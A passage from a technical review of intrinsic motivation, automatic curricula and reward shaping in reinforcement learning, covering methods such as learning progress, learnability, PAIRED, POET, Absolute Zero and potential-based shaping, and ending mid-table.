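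Someone trying every combination on a bicycle lock fails until the last try, but each failure leaves fewer combinations to test. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this latent learning progress in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. In 2024 they tested it on 175 students with a potion-brewing game, which researchers have since given to language models too. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions, added two or four ingredients in order and learned only whether the recipe was right. With four ingredients available and no repeats, a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24.

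For each unsolved potion, the researchers calculated the share of recipes still to try:

1 − (different recipes tried) / (possible recipes).

After six different failures with a two-ingredient potion, this share has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while the success rate is still 0. Once the player finds the recipe, the share drops to 0.

A model that combined success rate with latent progress best described an estimated 63% of players. A version that also included relationships between potions best described another 22%, and a model with success rate and ordinary progress only 12%. On average, players chose potions with low success rates and few recipes left to try. The model needs success rate as well as latent progress, because a solved potion has no recipes left and would remain the most attractive choice on latent progress alone.

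Many people stayed with one potion until they had solved it and then moved on, but a group of eight kept making a few potions they already knew. These eight succeeded on 67% of their turns during the game but only 46% in a final test that covered all the potions.

The game suited latent progress particularly well. A player goes from always failing at a potion to always succeeding as soon as they know the recipe, so ordinary progress has little to measure. It had more to measure in the monster game, where success rose gradually.

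For an artificial agent, latent progress could provide the missing signal before the first success, but only if the agent knows how many possibilities there are. If a puzzle had 24 candidate solutions, all of them wrong, the agent would try them all and then give up. With a million, it could be stuck almost indefinitely. The lock in the four activities poses a different problem because it opens through practice, not elimination. An agent would need to know that practice helps before it could count a failed try as progress.

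### What a need for competence could mean

Psychologists have a broader concept of the desire to get better. Self-determination theory, an influential account of human motivation, holds that people have a basic need for competence. In 2024, Sebastian Deterding and colleagues found that the theory's texts use "competence" to mean four different things. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, matched each meaning to reward formulas from reinforcement learning. The last column of the table follows from these formulas.

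| Meaning of competence | What satisfies the need | Example of a matching reward | After the agent masters a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Seeing that one's actions change something | Size of the change, divided by the square root of visits to the new state | Fades with repetition |
| Skill use | Having a chance to use a skill, or noticing that one is using it | How reliably the agent's state reveals which skill it is using | Stays high |
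| Task performance | Doing well at a task, or at one that demands skill | Closeness to the chosen goal | Stays high |
| Capacity growth | Gaining stronger skills or a wider range of them | Learning progress | Falls to zero for that skill |

Learning progress fits more than one row because Lintunen and colleagues also use it to model finding an opportunity to use a skill and performing at a suitable level. They reason that progress is highest when a goal is neither too easy nor too hard. They report no experiments with people or agents, so their work clarifies what the theory could mean but doesn't show which meaning describes people best.

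Rewards for using a skill or performing well could keep an open-ended agent working at the lock long after mastering it, while a reward for strengthening skills would let it move on. Widening the agent's range of skills is a separate aim. Lintunen and colleagues illustrate it with an agent from 2004 that starts learning a new skill the first time it observes each notable event, such as a light turning on. Its designers had to specify in advance which events were notable, which limited the range of skills it could learn.

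## Rewards for tasks of the right difficulty

Estimating a task's current difficulty is quicker than measuring learning progress, which requires comparing an agent's success now with its success earlier. An agent has little left to learn from a task it always completes and gets almost no guidance from one it always fails, so many designers steer it towards tasks in between. They usually give the reward for suitable difficulty to the program that chooses or invents the tasks, while the agent that attempts them earns an ordinary reward for success.

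### Learnability

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the task's learnability is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues and justifies it in several ways. The chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from is p, and the most the success rate can still rise is 1 − p, so their product is a rough measure of expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues had shown, for two simple kinds of learner, that always choosing the most learnable task is the same as greedily maximising expected improvement. Finally, p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass/fail result, so it measures how inconsistent the agent's results are.

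This variance matters in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models. The model attempts the same problem several times, say eight. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

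| Success rate | Learnability | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 75% or 25% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 95% or 5% | 0.05 | 66% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.01 | 92% |

A model wastes most of its attempts when it has become good at its training problems or they are far too hard.

### Learnability at the lock

At the lock, learnability follows the same curve as the squared prediction error of an agent that knows its chance of success, and peaks at 0.25 on the fiftieth try. The agent always succeeds at the dispenser and always fails at the puzzle, so both score 0. The noise screen also scores practically 0 if the goal there is to predict the whole next pattern. Like competence progress, learnability therefore singles out the lock.

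However, learnability undervalues the lock at the beginning. Every try improves the agent by the same amount, but learnability is 25 times higher on the fiftieth try than on the first. If the designer added learnability to the task reward, it would need a weight of more than 4 for the lock to compete with the dispenser on the fiftieth try, and more than 100 on the first. Until the agent's first success, measured learnability is also no better than learning progress at distinguishing the lock from the unsolvable puzzle.

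### Rewarding a task setter for regret

Learnability helps to choose among existing tasks, but an open-ended agent also needs new ones. In unsupervised environment design, a developer provides a world with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program chooses the settings. Random settings rarely produce a proper maze, and a program rewarded whenever the agent fails learns to build mazes with unreachable goals.

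Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid both problems with a method called PAIRED. It trains a task setter and two agents: the protagonist, which the developer wants to train, and an antagonist, which attempts the same mazes. The setter's reward is the protagonist's regret,

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

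where U is an agent's discounted return in the maze. The antagonist earns the same reward as the setter, and the protagonist earns its negative.

The setter gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents get a return of 0, or for a maze that both solve equally well. It is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist solves better than the protagonist, and discounting encourages it to start with the easiest of these. With γ = 0.99, a maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps and the protagonist fails gives a regret of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for one that takes the antagonist 50 steps. Once the protagonist can solve the shorter maze, the setter has to find a harder one.

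Strictly, regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, and the antagonist only stands in for that policy. If neither agent can solve a maze yet, the setter gets no reward for it, even if the maze is solvable. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, but they acknowledge that training several learners against each other may not converge.

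In their experiments, PAIRED agents solved longer and longer mazes as training went on, while agents trained in random mazes or against a purely hostile setter levelled off. The researchers then tested the agents on mazes designed by people, with ten trials for each of five seeds. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the hostile setter and none for those trained in random mazes. In another maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did.

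### Courses and walkers that develop together

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had earlier kept a whole population of tasks. Each is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, with its own controller. Walkers score points for moving forward and lose 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. POET starts with flat ground and repeats three operations:

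1. It makes altered copies of courses on which the walker scores at least 200. It keeps only copies on which current walkers score between 50 and 300, and gives priority to unfamiliar ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces the resident whenever a newcomer does better.

POET gives points for partial progress, so it can accept a course that no walker can finish yet, as long as one gets far enough to score 50. A pass/fail measure of learnability would rate the same course at zero. A predecessor of POET accepted only problems that some agent could already solve, which made it slower to reach harder ones.

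Wang and colleagues tested whether direct training could solve three difficult courses that POET had produced and solved. One had wide gaps, one had rough ground and one had high stumps. They trained new walkers from scratch on each course in five runs, and the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's walkers scored above 230 on all three. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle because trying to pass it risked losing 100 points. POET's walkers had the advantage of training in a large population, but more practice on the final course alone would not necessarily have helped a walker that had learned to stand still.

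POET can change only the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground, each up to a fixed maximum, so it can't invent a new kind of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which extends the method, acknowledges that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Dennis and colleagues also object that POET wastes computing time on courses it throws away, and that people have to choose the score limits.

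### When estimates of regret mislead

Most later methods for choosing levels had no antagonist and estimated regret from the agent's own records, usually in one of two ways. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the agent's best return on a level and subtracts the agent's average value estimate over the steps of an attempt. Positive value loss averages the agent's prediction errors, counting negative ones as zero.

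Rutherford and colleagues tested whether these estimates identify useful levels. They took an agent trained with one of the leading methods in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot navigates using distance sensors, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it also prioritized levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value estimates cause these problems, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't judge well how an attempt will go.

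Their alternative, sampling for learnability, drops the estimates and measures success directly. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. The current policy attempts 5,000 random levels.
2. The method keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. The agent trains for 50 rounds, each with half its levels drawn from this set and half generated at random.
4. The method discards the set and starts again.

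Rutherford and colleagues evaluated agents on the levels each found hardest. They tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the ones where it did worst so that a few unlucky attempts would not distort the result. Agents trained by sampling for learnability did best in all four test domains. However, all the methods had similar average success over the full range of levels in single-robot JaxNav, and most performed similarly on a set of hand-designed levels in MiniGrid, so the advantage there was mainly in avoiding bad failures.

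Another comparison supports the idea of regret itself. In JaxNav, the researchers scored levels by 1 − p but allowed only solvable ones, which comes close to true regret. Agents trained this way did as well as those trained by learnability. Without the filter, the same score ranked impossible levels highest, and agents trained with it did poorly. Learnability needs no filter, because a level with no successes scores 0, but it does need many extra attempts. These took little time in the fast simulators used here but would take much longer on a real robot. The method also depends on random generation producing useful levels often enough, which is unlikely in a very large space of possible worlds.

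### Difficulty after practice

An agent that can adapt during a task may fail at first and still succeed later, so its immediate success rate makes the task look too hard. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, therefore measures difficulty after a period of practice. The agent makes H attempts in a row at a goal and remembers what happened in each, and only the last K count:

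difficulty = 1 − (average success rate over the last K attempts).

For a beginner, the lock's immediate difficulty is 0.99. If the beginner gets 60 tries and only the last ten count, its average success rate over those ten is about 55%, so the difficulty falls to about 0.45. The lock now rates as a task of medium difficulty, while the puzzle's difficulty stays at 1.

Pappalardo's method, ULEE, uses this measure to set goals without a task reward. A search policy first explores the environment and gets a larger reward for reaching states that the main agent would find difficult. ULEE takes candidate goals from these states and picks one at random from those with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Because 60 attempts at every candidate would take far too long, a neural network predicts the difficulty from the agent's recent results. The main agent isn't told its goal and has to discover it from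 its rewards.

After training in small grid worlds, the ULEE agent was tested on new tasks. In 20 attempts, it reached more than twice as many goals as either an agent acting at random or one trained to develop a set of distinguishable skills. A version of ULEE that used immediate difficulty did worse, and the gap was wider in the harder worlds. Over 30 attempts at a task, the full version's average return rose by up to a factor of three. But in two of the three sets of worlds, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

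The results also depended on how goals were defined. The default goals specified how many objects of each kind should be present, while an alternative specified the exact layout of the grid. In a separate test where the agent had to unlock a door, average returns were 0.75 with the default and 0.02 with the alternative. Goals can be ranked by difficulty, but a designer still decides which goals the agent can express.

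### Language models that write their own problems

Language models can express almost any goal in words, including problems for their own training. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to both propose and solve programming puzzles. In some puzzles, the model is given a program and its input and has to predict the output. In others, it has to find an input that produces a given output. In a third type, it has to write a program that fits a set of examples. Python runs the programs and checks the answers, so the model can't reward itself for a wrong answer.

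The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the solver's success rate over several attempts:

proposer reward = 1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 if r is 0 or 1.

This formula favours harder problems than learnability does. With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns the proposer 0.875, while one that it gets right four times earns 0.5. But a very hard problem is risky for the proposer, because the solver may fail every time and the reward is then zero. For a true success rate p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, it is highest when p is about 6%.

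Zhao and colleagues trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and tested them on standard coding and mathematics problems written by people. The average score rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for the 14-billion-parameter model. On tests similar to the training puzzles, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off.

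The difficulty reward contributed little to these gains, and variety among the problems seems to have mattered more. In a separate test with a general 7-billion-parameter model, full training raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its instructions, the average still reached 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the proposer earlier problems that its new ones should differ from.

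Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found something similar in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. When they replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, final accuracy was 2% lower. They tested this only within Absolute Zero, with small models, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

### Problems without an answer key

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, extended the approach to questions that no program can check. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers each several times. The most common answer serves as the correct one. If m is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the challenger earns

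1 − 2 · |m − ½|.

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. If six of eight agree, it is 0.5.

Huang and colleagues report that a base model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. They also report that, after three rounds of training, a model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.8 points in general reasoning and another with 3 billion gained 3.7. The larger of these two models gained hardly more than the smaller one, unlike in Absolute Zero.

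The weakness is that m measures agreement rather than correctness. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer in five of eight attempts and the right answer in the other three. The vote marks the wrong answer as correct, so training makes the mistake more common, and the challenger earns 0.75 for the question. As more of the answers repeat the mistake, m rises and the question looks easy.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) treats such confident errors as a weakness shared by several self-training methods, because a model can't detect them from its own answers alone. It rewards the question writer for disagreement between different solvers instead. If one solver always answers 12 to a question and another always answers 15, each is consistent, and only comparing them shows that at least one is wrong. This reward would still miss an error that all the solvers share.

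*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies models that use tools to examine images, raises a different objection. The solver's uncertainty shows that a question is confusing, but not whether answering it would teach the skill the designer cares about, in this case knowing when to use a tool.

### Why self-made problems stop helping

A model that writes its own problems has an unlimited supply in principle, but its improvement levels off, partly because the problems become too alike. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's question writer soon settles on a few templates that reliably make the solver answer wrongly or inconsistently, at about the time the solver stops improving. The questions still look varied, and standard measures of diversity don't detect the repetition. The paper proposes randomly blocking parts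 of the question writer's vocabulary, which forces it to phrase and construct questions differently. This raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter solver by 4.4 points.

*R-Diverse* (2026) uses the term "diversity illusion" for questions that differ in wording but exercise the same skills. To address this, it compares questions by the reasoning skills they require and checks new questions against those from earlier rounds. In effect, this adds a novelty reward to the difficulty reward, and it works only if the measure of novelty reflects what the solver has to do.

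Problems can also become hard in useless ways. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They used 3,323 statements and trained for much longer than earlier studies had. One copy of the model, the solver, tried to prove the statements. For each one it could not yet prove, a second copy wrote an easier, related statement. When the second copy's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, its statements became increasingly convoluted. By the end, over 80% of them had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". Such statements are hard to prove, but practice on them did not help the solver with the original ones.

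Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the guide, which scores each new problem between 0 and 1 for relevance and clarity. The problem writer's reward is

(1 − s) × (guide's score),

where s is the solver's success rate. Problems that the solver never solves earn nothing, and neither do the easiest 30% in each batch. A clear problem solved once in eight attempts might earn 0.875 × 0.9, or about 0.79. A convoluted one with the same success rate and a guide's score of 0.1 would earn only 0.09.

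With the guide, the model passed the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement learning within 80 rounds and was still improving. The researchers estimate from a fitted curve that its final success rate would be 7% higher than that limit. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the statements than a related 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. However, the smaller model made far more attempts, with 6.3 million during training, or about 1,900 per original statement if attempts at invented problems are included.

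Using the guide still involves people. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the problems it produced and revised the guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw. The original statements also gave the problem writer a direction. An agent with no final task would have no such targets, so its guide would have to judge which problems are worth solving without them.

### Keeping the task setter and the solver in step

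A task setter that stops learning eventually fails to keep up with the solver. When Bailey and colleagues froze the problem writer, the solver soon had nothing left to learn from its problems. The solver can also cause trouble, because training tends to make a model's answers less varied. A solver that always tries the same proof either succeeds every time or fails every time, which gives the problem writer no signal about difficulty. To counter this, the researchers trained the solver only on problems with a success rate of 50% or less.

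Chae and colleagues saw the same loss of variety in Absolute Zero. They also found that the trained models did better than the originals when given few attempts at a problem, but that the originals did as well or slightly better when given many. Self-training had apparently made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. Chae and colleagues argue that it can't produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. This limit rules out little, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some small probability, and long training on well-chosen intermediate problems can make an unlikely solution common.

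Signals also weaken as a model approaches the top of a scale. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained a critic, a model that comments on an agent's attempt so that the agent can improve it. When they froze the critic, its comments became less useful as the agent's mistakes changed. They therefore trained both together and rewarded the critic for the improvement from an old score s₀ to a new score s₁, both at most 1:

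reward = ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)],

where η is a small positive constant. With η close to 0, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.69, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06. The critic therefore still has a reason to find the last few mistakes. It can't profit from making the agent worse and then better again, because the losses cancel the gains, as in potential-based shaping. Across four sets of tasks, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter agent was 77.9 with the critic and 70.6 with ordinary GRPO.

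### The coin-flip problem

Difficulty scores and learning-progress scores differ most on tasks that depend on chance. An agent that guesses the result of a fair coin flip succeeds half the time however long it practices, and it never learns anything. The table shows this task's rating under each score if the designer measures success over many attempts.

| Score | Value for the coin flip | Highest possible value |
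|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Absolute Zero's proposer reward | 0.5 | Just under 1 |
| R-Zero's challenger reward | 1 | 1 |
| True regret | 0 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 |

True regret for guessing a coin flip is zero because even the best policy wins only half the time. PAIRED's practical estimate of regret still rewards the setter for this worthless task. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Over several coin flips, the antagonist almost certainly guesses right at least once, so its best score is 1, the protagonist's average is 0.5, and the setter's reward is about 0.5. Measuring difficulty after practice doesn't exclude the task either. The coin flip's difficulty stays at 0.5 after any number of attempts, in the middle of the range from which ULEE picks its goals.

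Designers mostly avoid the problem by excluding chance. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to worlds without randomness where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Zhao and colleagues run every proposed program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, although a program with random outputs will sometimes pass. Neither solution suits an agent in a world where chance is unavoidable. Excluding randomness would also exclude the lock, whose outcome is uncertain until the agent has mastered it.

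Learning progress can be used to distinguish the lock from the coin, but only after enough attempts to tell a real change from luck. A newly written problem has no earlier results to compare with. Zhao and colleagues describe their proposer's reward as a measure of how much the model should improve by training on a problem, but they calculate it from a single batch of attempts made before that training. To measure the improvement itself, they would have to test the model on related problems before and after it trained on each new one, which would take much more computation.

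## Combining rewards and changing their weights during training

When an agent has both a task reward and an intrinsic reward, the designer must decide how much each should count. The usual answer is a weighted sum:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward.

According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers usually set β by hand and keep it fixed, although the right balance may vary between tasks, stages of training and states.

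### How a small bonus outweighs a success

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the goal is 100 steps away. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.37 at the start. A side room with a bonus of 0.004 per step is worth 0.4 if the agent stays there forever, so the best policy is to stay in the room and never reach the goal. Even if the agent can collect the bonus everywhere, it gets no more bonuses after finishing, so with any bonus above about 0.01 per step it earns more by never finishing.

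*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes because they build up. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't build up, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) includes a simple test of the conflict between novelty and task reward. An agent starts in a room of 15 × 15 squares, empty except for a coin worth 1. The episode ends when the agent takes the coin or after 200 steps. With a large enough novelty bonus, the best policy avoids the coin and visits the other squares. If the episode continued after the coin, the agent could take it first and explore afterwards.

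A bonus that never fades can permanently change which policy is best. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives an example with 100 levers, one of which yields a reward of 10 at every pull. The agent also receives a bonus equal to ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. If it always pulls the rewarded lever, it earns 10 per step and no bonus. If it cycles through ten levers including the rewarded one, its task reward drops to an average of 1 per step, but its bonus is about 23 (using natural logarithms). In the experiment, the agent kept switching between the rewarded lever and others.

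### Fading the weight

The designer can lower β to zero during training, so that the agent finishes by learning from task reward alone. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried this in Montezuma's Revenge with an RND novelty bonus that reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Over 20 runs, they finished with lower scores than agents that kept the full bonus, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The agents apparently depended on the bonus to keep reaching task rewards.

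*CURIO* (2026), a method for training language models, lowers the weight on its curiosity reward along a cosine curve but stops at a floor. If the floor is a tenth of the initial weight, the weight reaches it about 80% of the way through training. The policy is then still rewarded for curiosity at the end of training, so there is no assurance that it serves only the task.

Other methods shift weight between intrinsic rewards. *DreamSAC* (2026) starts with a novelty bonus and gradually shifts to one for probing the physics of a simulated world. Its designers set a longer transition for more complex bodies, such as a humanoid. *SuS* (2026) instead learns the weights of two intrinsic rewards during training.

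Fading the bonus to zero does not suit open-ended learning. Once it is gone, the agent returns to the dispenser, whether or not it has mastered the lock, and has no reason to try anything new.

### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

An agent can also learn several policies at once and use the exploring ones to gather experience for the others. Never Give Up does this with 32 policies, but estimates all their values with a single neural network. Its task policy, which ignores the bonus, did worse in the coin test as the designers raised the bonus for the exploring policies. The network had to represent very different values for different policies.

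Agent57, the successor to Never Give Up, uses one network for task value and another for intrinsic value, and adds them:

Q = Q_task + βⱼ · Q_intrinsic,

where βⱼ is the weight for policy j. This made the task policy much less sensitive to the size of the bonus. On ten difficult Atari games, Agent57's performance dropped by more than 20% without the separate networks.

### Letting a bandit choose the weighting

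Never Give Up gives all its policies equal time, while Agent57 treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem. Each policy has its own weight on novelty and its own discount factor. At the start of an episode, the agent picks a policy that has earned a high task return or rarely been tried in the last 160 episodes, except that it makes half of its training choices at random. It ignores older episodes because the policies keep changing.

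In 2020, Agent57 became the first deep-learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the Atari collection, compared with 51 for Never Give Up. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. The bandit accounts for only part of the improvement, since Agent57 also had separate value networks and learned from longer stretches of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent built on Agent57.

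The preferred weighting depended on the game. In Hero, a high weight on novelty generally worked best throughout training. In Gravitar and several other games, the agent began with exploratory policies with short time horizons, then moved to policies with less weight on novelty and longer horizons. In Skiing, it soon settled on a high discount factor.

The bandit evaluates each policy only by the score that policy earns, so a policy that finds a new area without scoring gets no credit even if another policy later scores there.

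### Learning the intrinsic reward from its effects

Instead of choosing among fixed rewards, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained a neural network to produce the intrinsic reward. They built on the optimal reward framework, but replaced its search over whole lifetimes with small adjustments during a single one:

1. The agent acts and records what happens.
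2. It updates its policy to increase the weighted sum of task and intrinsic reward.
3. It calculates how a slightly different intrinsic reward would have changed that update, and how this would have affected task return.
4. It adjusts the intrinsic reward in the direction that raises task return.

The learned reward improved scores in all 15 Atari games tested, by more than ten percentage points on a human-normalised scale in nine of them. However, Zheng and colleagues reported the best of up to 24 settings per game, while the comparison agent used its default settings. They also chose games where that agent already performed well, so the results are little evidence of how the learned reward performs in games where task reward is hard to find.

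They then tested five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, without tuning the method for each robot. Adding the learned reward improved performance for four robots and worsened it for the fifth, a four-legged "ant". In three of the five tasks, a policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards, so the learned reward had captured much of what the task required.

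The method looks only one policy update ahead, so it can miss the value of exploration whose benefits come much later. It also has almost nothing to learn from until the agent receives some task reward.

### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, but ordinary exploration bonuses aren't potential-based. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that neither of the two bonuses they tested is potential-based, so either may change the best policy.

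Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert a bonus into a potential-based form. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the method subtracts everything received so far, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on the first of 100 steps leads to a deduction of 0.27 on the last. Discounted back to the first step, the bonus and the deduction cancel, but the bonus can still guide the agent before it learns about the deduction.

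Large deductions at the end can teach an agent that the states near its goal are bad. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the final deduction average zero. The researchers tested this in an 8 × 8 DoorKey maze, with a bonus that shrank with repeated visits in an episode. The table shows how many training steps the agent needed before it reliably reached the goal.

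| Bonus strength and discount factor | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Converted bonus, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 2.95 million | 1.46 million | 1.67 million |
| 0.02, γ = 0.995 | Never | 2.88 million | 1.67 million |
| 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Never | 6.07 million | 1.26 million |

The conversion sped up learning and led to shorter routes with the two stronger bonuses, but with the weakest, the agent learned faster using the ordinary bonus. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to ignore the converted bonus before it solved the maze. Without normalisation, the converted bonus failed completely in the two harder settings.

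Long episodes cause a more serious problem. In a 1,000-step episode, a bonus of 0.1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 2,300 on the last. In the 2025 tests on Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this conversion never scored a point, although the researchers ran each version only once.

A generalised method can instead subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that any such conversion is equivalent to potential-based shaping. In Montezuma's Revenge, even with the best delay, a single step, agents scored significantly less than those with the ordinary RND bonus.

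The 2025 paper therefore proposes changing the bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions look best for the task, according to the agent's value estimates. These estimates are poor early in training, so one version phases in the correction gradually. Over 20 runs, this version scored higher than the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038).

### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues instead allow a bonus to reflect lasting gains in knowledge. They describe learning as a Bayes-adaptive problem, whose state includes the agent's whole history as well as its current situation, so a potential can measure what the agent has learned so far.

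In the lever example, suppose the potential is the number of different levers tried and γ = 0.9. After 50 levers, pulling a new one adds 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 to the reward, while repeating an old one adds 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5, so the new lever has an advantage of 0.9. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull adds −10, and the shaping no longer favours any lever. In the experiment, agents with this reward tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the right one.

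The researchers also tested three rewards in the hill-climbing task Mountain Car. When they rewarded the car's distance from the valley floor at every step, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the goal but didn't help the agent learn. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, the agent reached the goal sooner because rolling back no longer lowered its reward.

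### What the guarantees require

The methods protect the best policy under different conditions:

| Method | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fading the weight to zero | Enough training remains for the agent to learn from task reward alone | The best task policy is unchanged |
| Subtracting each bonus later | Episodes end, and a bonus never depends on later actions | The best task policy is unchanged |
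| Correcting the bonus with value estimates | The estimates are accurate enough, and training doesn't settle on a policy that one changed action would clearly improve | The best task policy is unchanged |
| A potential based on the agent's history | The potential has an upper limit and never falls | The best policy under the combined reward eventually comes as close as desired to the best task policy |

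The last result holds because a potential with an upper limit can't keep rising by significant amounts. For systems that learn how to learn, Lidayan and colleagues prove the stronger result that any potential based on history preserves the best learning algorithm.

None of these guarantees implies that the agent will learn faster, since setting every bonus to zero also preserves the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that most of these results concern the decision problem, not how an algorithm learns to solve it. With neural networks, a changing reward keeps moving the values the agent is trying to estimate. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, adding a constant to a potential measurably improved learning, although theory treats the constant as irrelevant.

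Preserving the best policy is the wrong aim for an agent with no task reward. Every policy has a task return of zero, so a bonus that keeps them equally good can't give the agent a lasting preference for one activity over another.

### Evolving an order of motives

In June 2026, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary search to find how the weights should change. The agent always received the full task reward, plus 0.003 times a weighted sum of three others, each loosely modelled on a stage of human development:

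- Agency gives 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, direction or what it is carrying.
- Novelty is the count-based bonus 1/√N.
- Reactivity rises from 0 to 1 as the agent gets closer to the goal.

Each weight followed a line through five adjustable points, so a schedule consisted of 15 numbers. Four evolutionary algorithms (CMA-ES, xNES, DE and L-SHADE) each started with 12 schedules and ran for 15 generations. To score a schedule, the study trained a PPO agent from scratch with one seed and measured its average task reward over 50 episodes. The study then used each algorithm's best schedule to train agents on ten seeds.

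The tasks were a 6 × 6 DoorKey maze and a small KeyCorridor maze. The comparison agents used task reward alone, equal weights, or a hand-written schedule that moved from agency to novelty to reactivity or in the reverse order. The table shows the average task reward and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| L-SHADE | 0.744 ± 0.083 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |
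| DE | 0.730 ± 0.119 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 ± 0.139 | 0.902 ± 0.105 |
| xNES | 0.672 ± 0.139 | 0.755 ± 0.223 |
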